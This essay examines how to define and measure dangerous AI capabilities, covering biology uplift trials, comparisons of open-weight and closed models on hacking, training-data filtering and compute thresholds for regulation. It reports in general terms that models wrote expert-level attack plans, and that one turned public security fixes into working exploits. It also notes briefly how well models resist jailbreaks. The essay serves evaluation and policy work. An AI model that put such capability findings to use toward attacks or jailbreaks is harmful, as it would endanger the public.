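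An ability-indexed definition gives a model the same rating whether a defender or an attacker uses it. Under a harm-indexed definition, the rating depends partly on who finds a flaw first and how quickly people install the fix. OpenAI argues that advanced models should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. If that happens often enough, such a model could reduce expected harm.

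However, net harm is a poor guide to choosing safeguards. If a model prevents ten attacks and enables five, it does more good than harm, but a safeguard that stops the five without affecting the ten is still worth having. A definition based on harm should therefore count harmful uses separately for decisions about which safeguards to add, and include the benefits for decisions about whether to release the model.

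Both definitions are hard to apply to combinations of models. Suppose a weak model solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts, but a quick check shows when it has succeeded. In 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Several models can also do different parts of a task. Shevlane and colleagues point out that users, hired workers or other AI systems can supply a capability that a model lacks. A test of one model on its own can miss these capabilities, and evaluators can't test every combination.

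Harm-indexed definitions have a less obvious problem. Suppose ten companies release equally good weak models, and an attack needs any five of them. Removing one model would not prevent the attack, because nine would remain. Each model's expected contribution to the harm is therefore zero, although the ten together make the attack possible. Avoiding this result requires assessing the models as a group.

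### Uplift as a middle position

Uplift is *p₁ − p₀* in the earlier formula, or the ratio *p₁/p₀*. It depends on the model, the user and the other tools available, so the same model can give one person a lot of uplift and another none. Researchers can measure uplift in an experiment, as they can an ability, but it is closer to harm because it excludes what people could have done without the model.

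The difference and the ratio between two success rates can give contrasting impressions. A rise from 1% to 4% is a fourfold increase but adds only 3 successes per hundred attempts, while a rise from 50% to 75% is a 1.5-fold increase and adds 25. The difference is more useful for estimating harm because it gives the number of extra successes.

Uplift also depends on what a model is compared with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices planned a hypothetical biological project with a model called Beam and ten used another model, Kimi K3. Because people could already use Kimi K3, the comparison suits the trial's question of what Beam's release would add to existing risk. But it could show no uplift even if both models help novices a great deal. The trial was also too small for a statistically significant result and included no laboratory work.

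Comparing each new model only with its latest rival can hide a large total increase. If five successive models each raise the success rate by 2 points over the one before, none exceeds a threshold of 5 points, yet together they add 10. OpenAI avoids this by comparing models with the tools of 2021. But a model can then count as giving substantial uplift even if equally good ones are free everywhere and withholding it would prevent little harm. OpenAI deals with this separately by allowing itself to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a comparable model without them. California's law fixes its reference point differently. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general type.

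Even a large uplift doesn't translate directly into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift in a laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The doubling is a judgement rather than a measurement, but a less than proportional increase makes sense because most novices have no wish to cause an outbreak, and some outbreaks could come from accidents or from experts who don't need the help.

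*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how far ability and uplift can diverge within one study. Non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only the internet, one used a model from the start, and one wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts who didn't know which group had written a plan rated its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

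The study by Gupta and colleagues separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. In all four areas, some model-assisted plans contained instructions that experts judged to be at the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological area. If dangerous capability is defined by ability, with expert-level instructions as the test, the model could count as dangerous in all four. The experts rated written plans, so the results don't show what anyone could have carried out.

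### Knowledge tests and laboratory trials

Biology offers the best comparison between tests of a model and trials with people. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use such knowledge. They gave 57 people computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks, with either the internet alone or the internet and several models. The 47 participants with scientific and programming backgrounds mostly did one task each, in one condition. The other ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between conditions over two months. The Virology Capabilities Test results come from these ten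 people, so they are not from a randomised trial.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading models without their usual safety filters. The participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

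| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, mean score | 0.277 | 0.051 |
| Long-Form Virology, mean score | 0.534 | 0.582 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core laboratory sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models did better than experts without them, who scored 0.222. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. The advantage of having a model also depends on what people can use without one. In Long-Form Virology, the second row of the table, both groups received the key scientific paper, and the advantage disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper already provided the most useful help, though an error in the instructions and some refusals by models also affected this task.

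In the laboratory, only four people with models and five without completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't rule out uplift. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

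*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for laboratory work. That is plausible, but the difference is smaller than the headline figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues' overall result of 4.16 for digital work is a ratio of odds, while the laboratory study's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. Accuracy in the digital study rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so its ratio of success rates is about 3.5.

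### Why the results differ

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that models had often given wrong advice on a task in which people had to choose components at a computer before assembling them by hand. A more obvious explanation for the lack of uplift is that laboratory work takes practical skill that text can't teach. This fits with participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rating YouTube as their most useful resource.

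The original records suggested that 56 people with models had chosen correctly but only 12 of them had succeeded, so manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right components and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the manual stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

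Another possibility is that novices don't get the best out of a model. In the digital study, models working alone often beat novices who had access to them. In the laboratory, 40% of participants with model access never uploaded an image, although images might have helped with troubleshooting. However, participants who used the models more were not detectably more successful at growing cells, so encouraging them to ask more questions might not be enough.

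### What the gap means for the definitions

A definition based on ability has to specify the task precisely. "Expert-level biological ability" could mean answering virology questions better than experts do, or it could mean guiding a novice through laboratory work. Some models had the first ability by early 2025, and a laboratory trial can't show otherwise. For the second, the question test is only a proxy, and the trial casts doubt on its construct validity. A developer might need safeguards under one reading but not the other.

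If dangerous capability is defined by harm, the trial is more relevant than the question test, but it estimates only one of the quantities that matter. It does not measure how many people would attempt an attack or how well society would respond, and it covers only novices working alone. METR, whose account is by one of the trial's authors, notes that it would be much harder to study whether models help teams of experts develop new weapons. Such teams may be few, but they start with more skill, so even modest uplift could make them more dangerous than novices.

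The result is also dated. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Harm estimates based on the 2025 trial could therefore be too low for current models.

METR suggests running trials about twice a year to validate the quicker tests that developers use for every release. This is a sensible way to link the two definitions, but it requires a stable relation between test scores and uplift, which one trial can't establish. The relation may also be far from linear. If a procedure has ten independent steps and a novice has an 80% chance of completing each, the novice has an 11% chance of finishing. With a 95% chance at each step, that rises to 60%. Moderate gains on a knowledge test could therefore make little difference in the laboratory for several releases and then make a large difference.

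## Whether dangerous capabilities hang together

Evaluators can't run a laboratory trial for every danger, so they often have to judge a model's ability in one area from its results in another. For example, they may use a model's hacking results to judge whether to worry about biology. How far they can trust such an inference depends on what, if anything, connects the abilities people call dangerous.

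### Four possibilities

Dangerous capability could simply be general capability. A model that is better at everything would also be better at hacking and virology, and no separate dangerous capability would be needed to explain why.

Dangerous capabilities could instead form a cluster of their own. Perhaps many harmful tasks need the same skill, such as planning around people who are trying to stop you. A model that was unusually good at hacking for its general level would then be unusually good at the other dangerous tasks too.

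Dangerous capabilities could also form several clusters, such as biology, cyberattack, persuasion and autonomous action, each held together by something different. Or "dangerous capability" could be a list of things people worry about. Each item would then have more in common with harmless skills in the same subject than with the other items, so writing exploits would be grouped with debugging, and dangerous virology with ordinary virology.

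To tell these apart, one has to remove the effect of general capability. If two tests correlate with general capability at *r₁* and *r₂*, and with each other at *r₁₂*, their correlation among equally capable models is

*(r₁₂ − r₁r₂)/√((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))*

Suppose a hacking test and a biology test both correlate with general capability at 0.8. General capability alone would make them correlate at 0.64, and their partial correlation, controlling for general capability, would be 0. If they correlate at 0.82 instead, the partial correlation is 0.5, so the tests have something else in common.

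| Possibility | Correlations among equally capable models | Effect of removing one dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | None between dangerous abilities | General capability falls too |
| One cluster | Positive between all dangerous abilities | Other dangerous abilities fall more than harmless ones |
| Several clusters | Positive within biology or within hacking, but not between them | Related dangers in the same area fall |
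| A list | Dangerous abilities correlate no better with one another than with harmless ones in the same subject | Harmless abilities in the same subject fall about as much as dangerous ones |

### Knowledge tests and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence in *Safetywashing*. They ran a PCA on 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks and used the first component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance, as a measure of general capability. They then compared this measure with scores on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers.

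More capable models knew more of the dangerous material. The correlations between capability and test score were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity. They are negative only because Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer.

A component that explains 70.8% of the variance in a set of benchmarks correlates with them at about 0.84 on average (the square root of 0.708). The three hazard tests therefore behaved almost exactly like ordinary benchmarks, as we would expect if dangerous knowledge were just general capability.

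But the study compared each hazard test with the general component, not with the other hazard tests, so it can't rule out a smaller cluster of dangerous abilities. The models also ranged in size from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, and this wide range probably inflated the correlations.

General capability predicted a model's knowledge well but its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) poorly. The share of jailbreaks that a model withstood correlated with general capability at only −0.28 to −0.43.

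### How far open-weight models trail

More recent evidence comes from the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. If dangerous capability is only general capability, open-weight models should lag closed ones by about as long in hacking as in everything else.

At first sight, dangerous capabilities don't seem to be correlated. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, matching the score the best closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier. In December, the research engineer Sebastian Raschka estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind closed models overall.

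According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of Raschka's work, he takes an open-weight model's score on a fixed version of a general index and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. The first such model to score as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Kimi's weights and 93 days before Raschka's cut-off of 3 December.

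The two estimates therefore concern different models as well as different subjects, and the choice of model matters a lot. At release, Raschka's gaps ranged from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. The 93 days also include the month after Kimi's release, so the figure will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka also ignores closed models that the public can't use, which can only shorten the gap.

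Several other estimates put these two in context. Mozilla looked at the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Lyptus Research did the same for hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of a harmless skill, understanding from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

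| Estimate by | Ability | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 |
| Mozilla | General, by task length | 4.4 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, by task length | 5.7 |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | 7 |

Open-weight models seem to trail further in some specific skills than they do in general, whether or not those skills could do harm. The gaps in hacking are mostly longer than the general ones, but so is the gap in furniture assembly, a harmless skill.

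The type of test may also explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8–10 months behind on those with private questions and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If they concentrate on popular general benchmarks, the general gap will look too short compared with the gap in hacking.

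Comparing the two gaps is fairer when the same evaluator measures both for the same model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It found that the model's overall capabilities resembled those of a closed model from December 2025, while its hacking ability resembled that of one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed by about six months overall but only four in hacking, whereas Barry's and Raschka's figures suggest a larger gap in hacking.

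Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had the opposite profile. The Decoder reports that it scored close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind in hacking and mathematics. Since it was also weak in mathematics, the weakness was again not limited to dangerous tasks.

There is less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the frontier in both hacking and biology. General capability would explain this result as well as a single cluster of dangerous capabilities would. None of these comparisons covers persuasion.

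It's also unclear whether hacking and autonomous action are separate capabilities. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks, but almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

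### Removing one ability and keeping the rest

Developers can also train a model without the material that teaches a dangerous ability and see whether its other abilities suffer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone create a biological threat. The models did much worse on tests of this knowledge but about as well on unrelated tests, and the gap persisted through extensive retraining on the missing material. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt.

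Moonshot tried something similar to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it removed hacking material from the middle stage of training and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Next Web's report on the release gives the previous model's score as 33%.

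Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points over the previous model. The removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. That fraction somewhat understates the effect, because the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. On a log-odds scale, the removal cancelled about 27% of the improvement. By either measure, most of the improvement in hacking remained.

The surviving part could come from hacking material that Moonshot missed, but most of it more likely comes from general coding skill. GLM-5.3 provides similar evidence. Z.ai announced it as a coding model with "emergent" hacking capabilities, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that every improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text.

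Both removals count against the view that dangerous capability is nothing but general capability, because if it were, a developer couldn't lower one without lowering the other. But the separation is partial, and it may work in only one direction. A model can be good at coding and still be poor at hacking, whereas being good at hacking seems to require being able to code.

Partial separation also doesn't show that hacking or dangerous biology is a natural kind, because filtering can isolate almost any topic that has its own texts, however arbitrary. A developer could remove everything about chess, or about the kings of Denmark, from the training data and get a model that was worse only at that topic.

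To find out whether dangerous capabilities form one cluster or several, a developer would have to remove hacking material from a model's training data and then test the model on biology, persuasion and long-term planning. Comparing it with a second model, trained with an equal amount of harmless programming text removed instead, would show how much of any loss was specific to dangerous material. If there is one cluster, the first model should do worse than the second on those three tests.

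On current evidence, dangerous abilities seem to combine a large general component with knowledge and skills specific to particular subjects. They are closest to a list of abilities, though hacking skills could still turn out to form a cluster. There is almost no evidence that all dangerous abilities form a single cluster.

### From one danger to another

If dangerous capabilities formed a single cluster, a hacking test would be useful evidence about dangerous biology even after we knew a model's general capability. If they form several clusters, evaluators can only use the test to predict other kinds of hacking. If "dangerous capabilities" is just a list, ordinary biology tests would be better predictors of dangerous biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results.

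Even general capability, with a correlation of 0.875, gives only a rough estimate of a model's dangerous biological knowledge. If scores follow a bell curve, a model one standard deviation above average in general capability should be 0.875 standard deviations above average in dangerous biological knowledge, but the 95% range runs from about average (−0.07) to nearly two standard deviations above it (1.82).

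General capability also predicts biological knowledge less well among leading models, which matter most. Suppose general capability varies a third as much among these models as it does in Ren and colleagues' data. If the part of biological knowledge that general capability doesn't explain varies as much as before, the correlation between the two measures falls from 0.875 to about 0.52. A general index can therefore separate leading models from weak ones, but it is a poor way to identify the most dangerous leading model.

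### Compute and general indices as triggers

A regulator can still use a rough measure to decide which models to examine. Training compute is appealing because a developer can estimate it before training the model. Ren and colleagues found or estimated the compute used to train 21 models. Across those models, compute tracked dangerous knowledge about as well as general capability did, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 once the signs are reversed.

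The relation between compute and capability changes as methods improve. According to The Decoder, Moonshot claims that Kimi K3's design gives 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute. If that is right, a model just under a compute threshold could match an older one that used 2.5 times the threshold. Another problem is that a rule that counted only initial training would treat GLM-5.3 exactly like GLM-5.2.

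A model can also do more when people spend more compute running it, even if its training compute stays the same. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens (pieces of text), and tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours when it had ten million.

A general index avoids some of these problems because it measures results, but Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. A small model built only for hacking might therefore never score high enough to trigger an examination. Epoch AI's hacking index uses many benchmarks missing from its general index, and it can rate models that have no general score.

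These weaknesses matter less if the trigger only starts an examination. A false alarm then wastes some testing time, while a miss could mean a dangerous model is released unexamined, so it makes sense to set the threshold low and add separate triggers for specialised models. Skipping the examination and treating the general score itself as a measure of danger would be a mistake.

### What low scores can rule out

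A low score on an ability can rule out a danger that requires that ability. A model that can't write a working program won't write a working exploit, and one that loses track of a task after three steps won't carry out a 32-step attack by itself. So a very low general score is reassuring on almost any of the four views.

A model that scores low on one dangerous task may still be able to do harm in another way. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. According to TechInformed, the model never managed to run code of its own choice, while the strongest comparison models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. But Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a network.

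The biology experiment suggests that a model that lacks dangerous knowledge may also do much better with a search engine. So evaluators who want to rule out a danger have to test the model with the documents, tools and budget an attacker could give it.

A model that trails the best ones can also be dangerous. GLM-5.3 is months behind in hacking, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had announced that ability in its Mythos Preview only that spring. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and it turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

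### A legal category without a natural kind

One could reply that none of this matters for regulation. Cannabis, heroin and LSD differ in their chemistry and their effects, but one law can control all three. Legislators need a category that people can apply in advance and that covers most of what worries them, and they can define one without discovering a natural kind.

A law can restrict dangerous AI abilities without a general concept of dangerous capability. It can list several abilities, each with its own test and threshold, and legislators can add to the list when a new danger appears. For example, China's draft export controls, as The Indian Express describes them, would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws.

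But a list doesn't support inferences from one item to the next. A chemist who finds no heroin in a sample still has to test for LSD. A law that exempted a model from biology tests because it had done badly at hacking would assume the two abilities are related, and legislators can't make them related by listing them together.

Thresholds in every category also need regular revision as defences change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges this difficulty for hacking in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A law could keep "cyberattack" on its list of dangerous capabilities for decades and still need a new test for it every year.
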